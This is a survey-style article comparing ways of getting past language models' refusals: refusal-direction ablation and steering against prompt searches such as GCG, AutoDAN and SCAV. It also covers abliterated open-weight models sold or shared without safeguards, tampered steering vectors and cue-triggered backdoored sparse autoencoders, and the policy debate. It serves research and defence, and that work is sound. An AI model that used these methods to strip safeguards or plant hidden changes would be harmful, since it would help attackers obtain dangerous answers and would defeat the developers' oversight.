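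The flaw rates for prompts count repetition, vagueness and replies that mix refusal with help, and GPT-4 seems to have counted plain refusals too. In another test in the paper, one set of GCG suffixes got no answers, but GPT-4 found flaws in 98% of the replies. So a flaw rate of 52% doesn't mean that half of the successful answers were garbled. The difference between the rates of answers and useful answers is a better guide to quality. On AdvBench, prompts got the 7B model to give answers to 60% of requests and useful answers to 44%, while changed activations got 96% and 92%. This comparison is rough because GPT-4 judged the two criteria separately, but it suggests that the prompts also made the answers worse.

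Reading activations helped the prompt search. Ordinary AutoDAN, which uses the same genetic search but scores prompts by output probabilities, got useful answers to only 14% and 10% of requests on the 7B model. The comparison between LatentBreak and LogitBreak points the same way.

Since both attacks use the same kind of classifier, most of the remaining gap probably comes from how far each can move the activations. The classifier's average estimate on the 7B model was 0.01% after the direct changes, but still about 70% after ordinary AutoDAN prompts. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, though, because the prompt search used only the last layer's classifier.

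A low estimate also doesn't guarantee a good answer. Xu and colleagues tested an older method, subtracting a "safety pattern", on the same model. The estimate fell to about 0.04%, but only 68% and 70% of replies were useful, and 70% had language flaws. Write access makes good answers possible, but a badly chosen change can still make them worse.

### The same prompts on GPT-4

Xu and colleagues also tried their prompts on a closed model, an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

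| Prompts sent to GPT-4 | Useful answers, AdvBench | Useful answers, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|
| SCAV prompts from Llama 2 7B | 52% | 20% |
| SCAV prompts from Llama 2 13B | 60% | 22% |
| Best of both SCAV sets | 80% | 36% |
| Best of SCAV and two other attacks | 84% | 54% |

The SCAV prompts clearly beat AutoDAN's on AdvBench, where AutoDAN got useful answers to 24% to 26% of requests, but only slightly on StrongREJECT, where AutoDAN got them for 16% to 18%. Success on the original model was a poor predictor of success on GPT-4. The prompts from Llama 2 13B succeeded more often on GPT-4 than on Llama itself for AdvBench (60% versus 28%), but less often for StrongREJECT (22% versus 46%).

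The paper reports inconsistent rates at which GPT-4 answered the 13B prompts on AdvBench, 48% in one table and 66% in another, though the useful rate is 60% in both. These results come from a version of GPT-4 that is more than two years old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

### Ablation and suffixes under three scorings

Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), in *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, gave both attacks the same target, the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues had found in Llama 2 7B. The suffix search, a modified GCG, looks for tokens that shrink the activations' component along this direction. In its broadest version, it minimises

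L = average of (r̂ · h)² over all layers and tokens

where h is the activation at one layer and token. Other versions targeted one layer, one token position or a single activation. All of them need gradients, so this is a test of prompts against steering and not of read-only access. Each search ran for 200 steps and produced a single suffix, which the researchers added to every test request.

They scored the replies by keywords, with a Llama Guard classifier and with the HarmBench classifier:

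| Attack | Keywords | Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ablation | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Suffix, all layers and tokens | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Suffix, one activation | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary GCG | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The best suffix nearly matches ablation under keyword scoring, but the HarmBench classifier finds harmful answers to 62% of requests with ablation and 1% with the suffix. Keyword scoring overstates success, since it counts 39% of replies as successes even when there is no attack, while both classifiers find no harmful replies.

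The suffix search's score improves whenever the refusal component shrinks, whatever the model writes next, so the search doesn't rule out suffixes that produce safe answers or nonsense. Ablation doesn't reward helpful answers either, but it leaves the request unchanged, while a suffix becomes part of the request and can make it less clear.

An extreme example of this problem comes from a faster suffix search, aimed at an agreeing reply, that Cakar and colleagues also ran on Google's Gemma 3 models. The search reached 100% by keyword scoring on the smallest model, even though that model had become incoherent.

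Which suffix looks best also depends on the scoring method. The version that targets all layers and tokens does best under keyword scoring and Llama Guard, but HarmBench ranks it below the version that targets one activation. Both classifiers' scores are so close to zero that neither ranking means much. The paper's conclusion that suppressing refusal everywhere works best therefore depends mainly on keyword scoring.

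These results come from one model released in 2023 and a short search for one suffix to fit all requests, so they aren't enough to judge suffixes in general. Ordinary GCG got no harmful answers here, but Cakar and colleagues cite a success rate of 88% on the same model after a longer search.

### How far to trust the scores

Keyword scoring can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Young compared it with WildGuard, a model that detects refusals, on 42 models edited to refuse less. Keyword scoring classified 39.9% of full replies as refusals, while WildGuard classified 31.5% as refusals. Long answers often comply and then add a warning near the end, which keyword scoring counts as a refusal. When Young scored only the start of each reply, the two averages were close, but the two methods still differed by about 7 percentage points on a typical model.

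In Young's main tests, the HarmBench classifier labeled 75.1% of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful. The rest may have been safe or useless, as many replies were after ablation in the Llama 2 test.

Harm classifiers also make mistakes, but probably not enough to explain the gap between 62% and 1%. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people rated replies without seeing the classifier's labels. Llama Guard 3 matched the raters on 94.8% of the 97 replies where they agreed with each other. In all five of its errors, it counted a safe reply as a successful attack. Both raters found four of 67 replies it had marked as successful attacks to be incoherent.

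### Answer quality after a prompt attack

Even a good harm classifier can't usually tell whether dangerous instructions are correct. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got around this by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and biology. They then attacked the models and checked the answers. They define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

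counting only the questions that the attacked model answers. For example, if a model normally solves 80% of problems but only 60% of those it answers under attack, the tax is 25%.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between the eight attacks and had no clear relationship with their success at getting past refusals. PAIR cut accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%, even though the researchers told it to rewrite only the text around the question. Fine-tuning the model to answer again did little damage, as did prompts containing many examples of compliant answers. So prompt attacks don't always make answers worse, but those that substantially rewrite a request can make them much worse. This is a concern for searches like LatentBreak, because checking that a rewritten prompt keeps its intent doesn't show that the answer is good.

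Stronger models may lose less of their performance when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6, at its maximum thinking effort, lost only 7.7%. Nikolić and colleagues had found no such improvement between the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1. The results could differ because 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which a stronger model can decode more reliably. That advantage may not carry over to requests reworded in ordinary language.

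### Abilities lost after refusals are removed

Editing a model can lower its performance, although Arditi and colleagues found little change on most standard tests. The scores of Young's 42 edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points on average across five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and coding, but some edits lowered scores far more. Some models rescale each component's output, which weakens the edit. Young tried a correction for this that removed more refusals from Gemma 4 31B, but it lowered the model's scores by 21.4 points on average and by 53 points on one coding test.

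Multi-step reasoning seems particularly vulnerable, since an error in one step can carry through to the final answer. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025), an earlier comparison of editing tools, found that scores in grade-school mathematics changed by between +1.51 and −18.81 points, depending on the tool and the model. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that four reasoning models generally did worse on difficult mathematics, science and logic questions after ablation of the refusal direction.

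*The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) found that moderate steering of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models succeeded on more than 90% of requests with fairly coherent answers, but stronger steering lowered the coherence score from 3.74 to 2.14.

An attacker cares most about whether the edited model completes more tasks. *Abliterated, but Better?* (Zabihi and Pelaseyed, 2026) compared original DeepSeek and GLM models with versions that other people had edited to refuse less, using one set of 78 cybersecurity tasks and another of 120. The edited DeepSeek model was 3.85 percentage points worse on the first set and 1.67 points better on the second, but both differences could be due to chance. The two GLM versions tied on the first set, but on the second the edited version solved 36 tasks while the original solved 22.

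That gain is hard to attribute to the removal of refusals. The researchers examined excerpts of the models' work and found no link between the extra successes and refusals by the original model. In separate runs through commercial providers, the original GLM did better on the same 120 tasks, although those runs may have used different versions of the models. Zabihi and Pelaseyed, who work for Superagent Technologies, note that the edited models may differ from the originals in other ways. Their results suggest that removing refusals adds little where the original model already attempted the task.

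### Method or search budget

Write access does better in these experiments partly because the prompt searches were short. GCG's results on Llama 2 7B range from no harmful answers to a reported 88% success, depending on the search and the scoring. On GPT-4, trying both sets of SCAV prompts and taking the best result raised useful answers on AdvBench from 60% to 80%. *The Geometry of Refusal* also compares steering with GCG, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, but gives GCG only 100 steps.

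Reading activations can speed up a search for attack prompts. *Refusal Before Decoding* (Collu, Conte and colleagues, 2026) changed AutoDAN so that a probe scores each prompt from activations partway through the model. The search can then skip the remaining layers for most candidates, which cut the time per round by up to 72% with similar success rates. On small models, the search often reached its limit whichever score it used, so extra searching can make up for poor guidance on an easy target. The probe made more difference on larger models that resisted better.

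How well an edit removes refusals also depends on the search budget. Young used a limited search to make each of 42 edited models, and WildGuard classified 31.5% of their replies as refusals. For eight edited models that other people had published, the figure was only 6.4%. The two groups don't cover all the same original models, but on two of the newer ones the published edits left far fewer refusals than Young's.

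*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, almost surely no prompt can exactly reproduce a steered model's activations, so a larger budget would not let an attack that only reads activations match them exactly. A model with a limited input length has finitely many possible prompts, which produce only isolated points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector to one of these points almost never lands exactly on another. Even if an attacker chose the vector to force a match at one token, the activations would almost surely diverge at the next.

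This doesn't limit the success of prompt attacks, however. The same argument applies to a tiny, random change that has no effect on the model's answer. A prompt only needs to produce activations that lead to a harmful answer, even if they don't match a steered model's. Mishra and colleagues have better support for their warning that successful steering doesn't prove that a prompt could do the same.

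A longer search could therefore plausibly close much of the gap in refusals, but it is less likely to close the gap in answer quality. An attacker with write access can keep the original question and choose a milder edit if the answers get worse. A prompt search has to change the text the model is answering, and searching longer for a weaker refusal signal does not prevent those changes from altering the question.

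## Who can change a model's activations

Only someone who controls the computer running a model, or a component that its software loads, can change the model's activations. The obvious threat is a person who downloads an open-weight model and edits it to get answers that the original would refuse. A supplier can also hide a harmful change in a component that other people load into their models, and a developer can accidentally weaken refusals while steering for another purpose.

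### People who run open-weight models

Someone who wants to remove an open-weight model's refusals needs the weights, enough hardware to run the model, and a few hundred example requests for computing a refusal direction. They don't need the developer's permission or an account that the developer could close. The edited model answers most of the requests it used to refuse, including ones nobody had in mind when making the edit. They can also make the edit permanent and give the model away.

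Removing models' safeguards is already common. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Some of the makers advertise their models for cyberattacks. The total is hard to interpret because tags such as "uncensored" don't specify whether the maker ablated a direction or fine-tuned the model, and many entries may be variants of the same few originals. It also doesn't measure how many people use the models to do harm.

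Much of the recent argument concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques, including editing the weights. In *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, Wright (2026) reports that the original model scored about 90% on three public tests of refusal. The edited version scored 3% on JailbreakBench, 2% on HarmBench and 12% on StrongREJECT, and Anthropic found no significant loss of ability.

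Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but the drop is about as large as earlier experiments on other models would suggest. In one example Anthropic published, the edited model went through ethical reasons not to help a user "kill people", dismissed them and decided to help. Like the edited Llama 3 8B, it could still recognise a request it should reject.

Companies have begun to sell such models too. Wright (2026) reports in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* that on August 31, 2026, a US startup launched its latest model, a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, in *AI安全擔憂之際* (2026), adds that the company removed refusals by orthogonalization and markets the model for offensive security work and for testing AI agents. The seller has kept some limits that somebody editing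 a model at home wouldn't have to keep, and the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The buyer needs only an account with the seller, not write access.

### How platforms, experts and governments have responded

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. It's unclear whether this covers a model edited to remove refusals, because someone may make that edit for other purposes. In early October, the platform took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. But Stokel-Walker found that other edited models from the same uploader, including another version of GLM-5.3, were still available in November. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had treated them differently. If the name was the reason, an uploader could satisfy the policy by describing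 the same weights in milder terms.

George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called edited models "certainly problematic" because they give anyone, whatever their intentions, nearly the best abilities available. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he thinks offering the result to everybody is different. The developer of one editing tool regards safety training as censorship and says that removing it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Arditi told the same reporter that he feels "a bit torn".

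Other critics object mainly to the commercial side. 商傳媒 quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who finds it shocking that US companies can sell dangerous capabilities without oversight. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen expects a grey market in which companies shop for models without refusals.

In September 2026, US rules did little to address this. The Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework in August under which major developers submit new models to safety checks before release, but it excluded open models, and no federal policy required developers to build in particular safeguards. Wright reports that technology executives signed a document at a White House summit on September 29 agreeing that AI companies should "self-police".

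The government had also considered stronger measures. In July, reports that it might ban the domestic use of Chinese open models prompted Nvidia to publish an open letter defending open weights. As part of its case, Nvidia argued that open weights help safety because flaws are more likely to be found when many researchers can examine a model. Wright lists Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies that didn't sign, but Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt, says that OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, leaving only Anthropic. A ban would be easier to enforce against law-abiding companies than against an attacker who already has a copy of the weights.

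### Authorized security work

People who defend computer systems have to ask some of the same questions as attackers, because they look for weaknesses in software, work out whether an attacker could exploit them, and test the repairs. A model that refuses requests because of alarming words will therefore sometimes refuse defenders. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports a case from July in which Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model during an attack after a leading commercial model had refused to help. The case is a good argument for having an open-weight model available but a weaker one for editing it, since the model may answer such requests without any edit.

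If a model refuses a test of dangerous abilities, evaluators can't tell whether it could have done the task. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) treat removing refusals as a way around this problem and ask what else the removal changes. They tested three small Qwen2.5 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on 30 defensive security tasks, 20 ordinary tasks and 10 harmful requests outside any authorized work. Among other treatments, they ablated directions and fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. All scores run from 0 to 1.

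| Treatment | Security score | Security refusals | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Prompt explaining that the work is authorized | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Random direction ablated | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Refusal direction ablated | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Four refusal directions ablated together | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
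| Fine-tuned on security tasks | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless general tasks | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Ablating the refusal direction seems to do a defender more harm than good here. The security score barely rose, while unsafe compliance went from 3 of 30 answers to 14. The gain was small partly because the original models refused only 17% of the security tasks, so even full marks on every refused task would have raised the score to no more than about 0.63. Most of the failures came from a lack of skill, which ablation can't fix.

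Fine-tuning on security tasks did much better, but its score of 0.87 probably overstates how well it worked. The training examples covered the same kinds of task as the test, and the scoring used simple rules, so the models may have learned what a good answer looks like as well as how to find one. When Isaac and Gervais ran the code from four repair tasks, the fine-tuned models passed half of them and the original models passed a quarter. Models with four directions ablated also passed half.

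The ablation results are shaky too. In an earlier, smaller test in the same paper, ablating the refusal direction lowered the security score of the 3-billion-parameter model from 0.61 to 0.53, but in the main test it raised the score from 0.39 to 0.54. Unsafe compliance rose in both tests. It's also odd that removing one direction raised unsafe compliance so much while removing four left it unchanged, although a repeat with three random seeds on one of the models gave the same ordering. The researchers estimated their directions from only 24 example prompts and changed activations at a selected layer rather than at every layer.

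A larger model that has the skill but often refuses could gain more from having its refusals removed. The edited GLM model that Zabihi and Pelaseyed tested did better than the original on one set of security tasks, though they couldn't trace the gain to fewer refusals. Still, a defender has reason to first try a prompt that explains the authorization, since it needs no write access and slightly lowered unsafe compliance in this experiment.

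When an evaluator needs to suppress refusals, Isaac and Gervais prefer steering the model during a run to editing its weights, because steering leaves no edited model that could leak.

### Does ablation add to the risk of open release?

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that their ablation method doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights, because people could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning. Critics answer that ablation is cheaper than fine-tuning and that models are now much more capable.

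A 2024 estimate put the cost of ablating refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5, though larger models may cost more. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the price of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200, but this is a blogger's figure and only a rough guide. Either sum is small for a criminal group. Only the person who edits the model saves money by choosing ablation over fine-tuning, because everyone else just downloads the finished model.

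A cheaper method could still matter by helping people publish more edited models, and sooner. The startup launched its version of GLM-5.3 in the same month that Z.ai released the original, but fine-tuning might not have taken much longer.

Vonk reproduces some of Anthropic's capability results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because of such abilities, did so in 56. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 scored 4%, Claude Mythos Preview 6% and GLM-5.2 zero. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports a separate test by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

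This makes removing refusals more dangerous than it was in 2024, when the best open models could do far less, but it makes fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts more dangerous by the same amount. The two sides are partly answering different questions. Arditi and colleagues compared ablation with other ways of removing safeguards from the same model, while Kurtz and others compare a world that has capable models without refusals to a world that doesn't. Someone can agree with Arditi and colleagues about the method and still conclude that releasing the weights of a very capable model is a mistake.

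In one set of Anthropic's tests, according to Stokel-Walker, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its restrictions. This suggests that the 100% in the range reported by Fasano and colleagues comes from editing the model, and that even their weakest technique worked about two times in three. If so, an attacker who can retry loses little by not editing the model, at least for single questions. The loss could be much larger for a long task that one refusal can stop.

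Settling the dispute about the method would require an experiment in which people of similar skill start with the same capable model and have the same money and time to get past its refusals by ablation, fine-tuning or prompts. The experiment should measure how many harmful tasks they complete in a safe test environment, since a model that rarely refuses may still give poor answers. If the ablation group did no better than the others, that would support Arditi and colleagues. If people without training in machine learning succeeded only with ablation, the critics would have a strong case.

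Evidence from real misuse would help show whether publishing edited models adds to the harm. Investigators could record which model an attacker used, how its refusals were removed, and whether the attacker made the edit or downloaded it. Hugging Face's removals could also serve as a natural experiment. If attackers switch to another edited model after a takedown, the removed upload made little difference. If they give up or go back to weaker tools, Woodward is right that mass distribution matters even though experts could remove refusals themselves.

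If developers learn to prevent fine-tuning attacks but not ablation, the argument that ablation gives attackers nothing beyond fine-tuning will no longer hold.

### Suppliers of tampered components

Developers also share steering vectors, and the sets of texts used to compute them, just as they share models. A malicious supplier can exploit this without access to the victim's computer. The supplier needs a copy of the same open-weight model to prepare the vector or texts, and a victim who trusts them.

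Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026). Their vectors had innocent purposes, such as making a model answer in Spanish or write in lowercase. Small changes to the example texts made the resulting vectors suppress refusals as well. With the tampered vectors, the models gave harmful answers to between 20% and 55% of 100 harmful requests, 19 to 51 percentage points more than with untampered vectors for the same purposes. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote and counted incoherent ones as safe, so these figures don't have the weakness of keyword scoring.

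The vector still served its stated purpose. In six of the eight combinations of model and purpose, the share of harmless requests on which it had the intended effect stayed within 7 points of the untampered vector's. A user who recomputed the vector from the supplied texts would get the same result, because the tampering is in the texts. Comparing the vector with the model's refusal direction does help. Removing the part of the vector that lies along that direction undid about 82% of the increase in harmful answers without spoiling the intended effect on harmless requests.

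The victim is the person who loads the vector, and the attacker gains nothing until somebody sends a harmful request. The attack therefore makes most sense against a developer who offers a steered model to the public. With only an ordinary customer's text access, the vector's supplier, or anyone else who notices the change, can then ask plain questions and get answers that the original model would have refused.

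Sparse autoencoders can also carry hidden changes. When researchers steer with one, it rebuilds each activation from its features, and the rebuilt version replaces the original inside the model. Whoever supplies the autoencoder therefore has some control over what happens in all later layers. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026) showed that a tampered autoencoder can make an unchanged model add unrequested code to the programs it writes. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one version, the model added the code only when the prompt contained a particular cue, so an ordinary test would probably miss the tampering.

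Several standard measures of an autoencoder's quality changed relatively little, and the features that a user would inspect for a given activation stayed the same. The added code was a harmless line that prints a greeting, and Ahlers and colleagues didn't try to remove refusals. The same approach could probably do so, since other changes to activations easily weaken refusals, but that is an extrapolation from their results. Both papers prove that such attacks are possible in small models, but they aren't evidence that anyone has carried one out.

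### Developers who steer for a harmless purpose

Even a steering vector that no one has tampered with can weaken refusals. In tests by Aidakhmetov and colleagues, one such vector, meant to make Gemma 2 2B write in lowercase, led the model to give harmful answers to 25% of the harmful requests. The paper *Rogue Scalpel* examined this kind of accidental effect in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters.

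The paper's simplest experiment added a random vector to the residual stream, which raised compliance with 100 harmful requests from 0% to between 2% and 27%, depending on the model. The researchers then steered with features from sparse autoencoders, which are meant to represent recognisable concepts, and compliance rose by a further 2 to 4 percentage points. The most effective features had nothing to do with harm. One, for "Portugal", made Llama 3.1 8B answer in Portuguese and comply with requests that it normally refused. Of 1,000 features, 353 each produced compliance with at least five of the 100 requests, and the strongest produced compliance with 35.

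Steering with differences in means had the same side effect. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards Russian raised compliance to 12.4%, while steering towards Arabic raised it to only 0.9%. The researchers suspect that this ranking of languages is specific to the model.

These vectors are very unlikely to have worked by happening to point against the refusal direction. In a space with d dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random direction and a fixed one has a standard deviation of about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, so fewer than one random direction in a thousand would have a similarity above 0.05. Yet 387 of 1,000 random directions unlocked at least five requests. Real activations don't spread evenly in all directions, so this calculation is approximate, but the gap is very large. A vector that unlocked one request also usually failed on others, which we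 wouldn't expect if all the vectors worked by cancelling one shared signal.

This doesn't rule out that the same refusal mechanism is involved. In the two-dimensional example from earlier, the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the model refuses when the two coordinates add up to more than 6. Adding (−20, 15) to the harmful request at (5, 5) gives (−15, 20). The added vector is perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the component along that direction is still 7. But the sum has fallen from 10 to 5, so the model answers. A large enough vector can therefore disrupt a later step in the refusal mechanism without changing the component along the measured direction. In real models, later layers that mix perpendicular directions could have a similar effect.

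A deliberate attacker has little reason to steer with a random vector, since ablating the refusal direction works far better. The risk is to a developer who steers for tone, language or formatting and checks only that the steering has the intended effect. This developer can weaken refusals without meaning to, and gains nothing from it. Users who send harmful requests do benefit, and they may not know that the model is steered. A given vector unlocks some requests and not others, so a short list of test prompts could easily miss the problem. Nobody can draw up a reliable list of dangerous features in advance either.

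### Customers of closed models

An ordinary customer of a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT can't edit a weight, load a steering vector or swap in a tampered autoencoder. The company keeps the weights private and runs the model on servers it controls, and the customer sends text to those servers and gets text back. Some companies sell fine-tuning, but they can screen the training examples and test the result before anyone uses it.

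If a provider offered steering as a feature, the risk would depend on how much freedom customers had. Customers who could supply any vector could subtract a refusal direction, if they could compute one for that model. A fixed set of vectors for tone or style would be much safer, but the *Rogue Scalpel* results suggest that the provider would have to test each one on many harmful requests. A provider that steers its own model without telling anyone would need to run the same tests, because customers could exploit weakened refusals without any special access.

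Someone with stolen weights for a closed model and the hardware to run them could edit the model as they would an open-weight one, and the company couldn't close their account or filter their prompts.

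## Who can only read activations, and whether prompts transfer

Someone who can read a model's activations can usually change them too. The model normally runs on a computer they control, and software that copies a vector out can just as easily write a different one back. If nobody has read-only access in practice, latent-guided prompt search gets the same result as steering, but more slowly.

Published searches do little to answer this objection. Collu and colleagues assume an attacker who can read activations but can't modify the weights, the training data or the system's other safeguards. But they ran their two smaller models on their own graphics card and the largest on rented ones, so they could have edited the weights. The restriction was a rule of the experiment, which they describe as diagnostic.

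The objection is right for someone who only wants answers from a model on their own machine. Prompt search makes more sense when the attacker can't modify the target model, or when the aim is to find out what prompts can do.

### The same model on somebody else's server

Many companies build products on open-weight models. An attacker can download the same weights, study the local copy in any way they like, and send the prompt they develop to the company's copy. Steering the local copy doesn't affect the company's. An attacker who only wants harmful text can get it from the local copy, but this limit matters if they want something that only the company's system has, such as its tools or its customers' data.

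A prompt should transfer well here, because both copies compute essentially the same activations from the same text. But the company may add a system prompt or screen requests before they reach the model. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's service rejected some of the prompts sent to o1 models before the model saw them. Transfer experiments normally compare two different models, so they don't measure how much less often a prompt works on a product than on a local copy with the same weights.

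### Services that show activations

The clearest case of read-only access would be a service that returns a model's activations for any prompt but doesn't let users change them. Such a service is a plausible threat, but there is no well-known example. The best-known research platforms let users change activations as well as read them. The US National Deep Inference Fabric allows researchers to do both remotely on large open-weight models, and Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability research, displays activations and offers steering. Companies that sell access to closed models normally return text and sometimes output probabilities, but not activations.

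Such a service wouldn't have to reveal whole vectors to help an attacker. The search by Collu and colleagues needs one number for each candidate prompt x, a probe's estimate that the model will refuse:

score(x) = −P(refusal | activation for x)

If a company displayed a refusal probe's output beside each reply, customers would get this number without training a probe or seeing an activation. A website that showed activations only for a fixed collection of texts would be much less useful, because the search has to score new wordings.

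Outside auditors are the people most likely to have read-only access, since a company may let them observe a model's internal states but not change them.

### What an auditor learns from steering

An auditor may also have good reason not to change activations, such as wanting to learn how a model behaves for customers who can only send text. Mishra and colleagues recommend reporting the success of prompts and of steering separately. They compared two attacks on Llama 3 8B and on a version that had gone through latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to behave safely even when its activations are disturbed. One attack forced the reply to begin with an agreeing word, and the other steered the model away from refusal.

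| Model | No attack | Forced first word | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| With latent adversarial training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.0% |

An auditor who tried only steering would conclude that the two models were about equally weak. But the figures come from keyword scoring on 572 requests, and the zero is for only one simple attack, so it doesn't show that the trained model resists prompts in general.

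A prompt and a steering vector may get past refusals in different ways. Mishra and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B prompts containing up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. With 32 or more examples, the model often complied, but its activations had moved further from those of the steered model.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a related result for tasks other than refusal. In a Qwen model, steering vectors 77 times as large as the typical natural change in activations produced 54% of the effect of copying natural activations into all the remaining layers. In a Llama model, vectors 26 times as large as the typical change produced 82%. Steering at the natural size did very little. A steering result can therefore depend on changes far larger than those the model typically makes by itself, so auditors have good reason to test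 prompts as well.

### Suffixes that imitate steering

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, approached the question from the other side and looked for text that reproduces the effect of a steering vector. The method first adds the vector at the template tokens just before the reply and records the resulting activations, t. It then searches for a suffix s that produces similar activations a without any steering:

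L(s) = sum of ‖a(request + s) − t‖² over the template tokens and several layers

This search needs gradients, and creating the target takes write access. The finished suffix is only text.

With a vector for a harmless behaviour, answering in German, the suffixes made four small models reply in German to between 87% and 100% of 30 English requests. Results were weaker with a vector pointing away from refusal, which Akar tested on 22 harmful requests.

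| Model and method | HarmBench classifier | Keyword scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, steering | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, imitating suffix | 27.3% | 90.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary GCG | 13.6% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, imitating suffix | 40.9% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, ordinary GCG | 50.0% | 100.0% |

On Gemma, the suffixes avoided refusal phrases slightly more often than steering did but produced harmful answers only about half as often. They succeeded six times on Gemma, compared with three for ordinary GCG, and nine times on Qwen, compared with eleven. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that optimizing a suffix to imitate a steering vector works better than optimizing it to elicit an agreeing reply.

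These suffixes are compatible with the proof by Mishra and colleagues, which rules out exact matches and leaves close ones for later work.

### Why text can transfer when vectors don't

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the difference with two models that behave identically but arrange their activations differently. Suppose that the first model turns a text x into an activation φ(x) and computes a score w · φ(x). The second rotates every activation by R and rotates w to match. Since a rotation doesn't change dot products, the two always agree:

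(Rw) · (Rφ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Rewording the prompt therefore changes both scores by the same amount. But adding a vector δ to the activations changes the first score by w · δ and the second by (Rw) · δ, and these can be quite different.

The two-dimensional model from earlier refuses when the two numbers in its activation add up to more than 6, so w = (1, 1). Suppose the second model's activations are the first model's rotated by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The second model's w is then (−1, 1).

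| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | (5, 5), score 10 | (−5, 5), score 10 |
| Reworded request | (2, 1), score 3 | (−1, 2), score 3 |
| Original request with (−3, −4) added | (2, 1), score 3 | (−8, 1), score 9 |

The rewording works on both models, while the added vector works only on the first, where it has the same effect as the rewording. If R is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack vector for one model has an effect on the other that averages zero and is typically about 1/64 as large.

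Real models don't behave identically, so this can't explain how often prompts transfer. Gupta and colleagues also tested eight language models with "soft prompts", free vectors placed before the request, but these seldom made a second model's answers more harmful. Text suffixes built on pairs of vision-language models sometimes transferred, with success rates from 0% to 100% on 14 other models.

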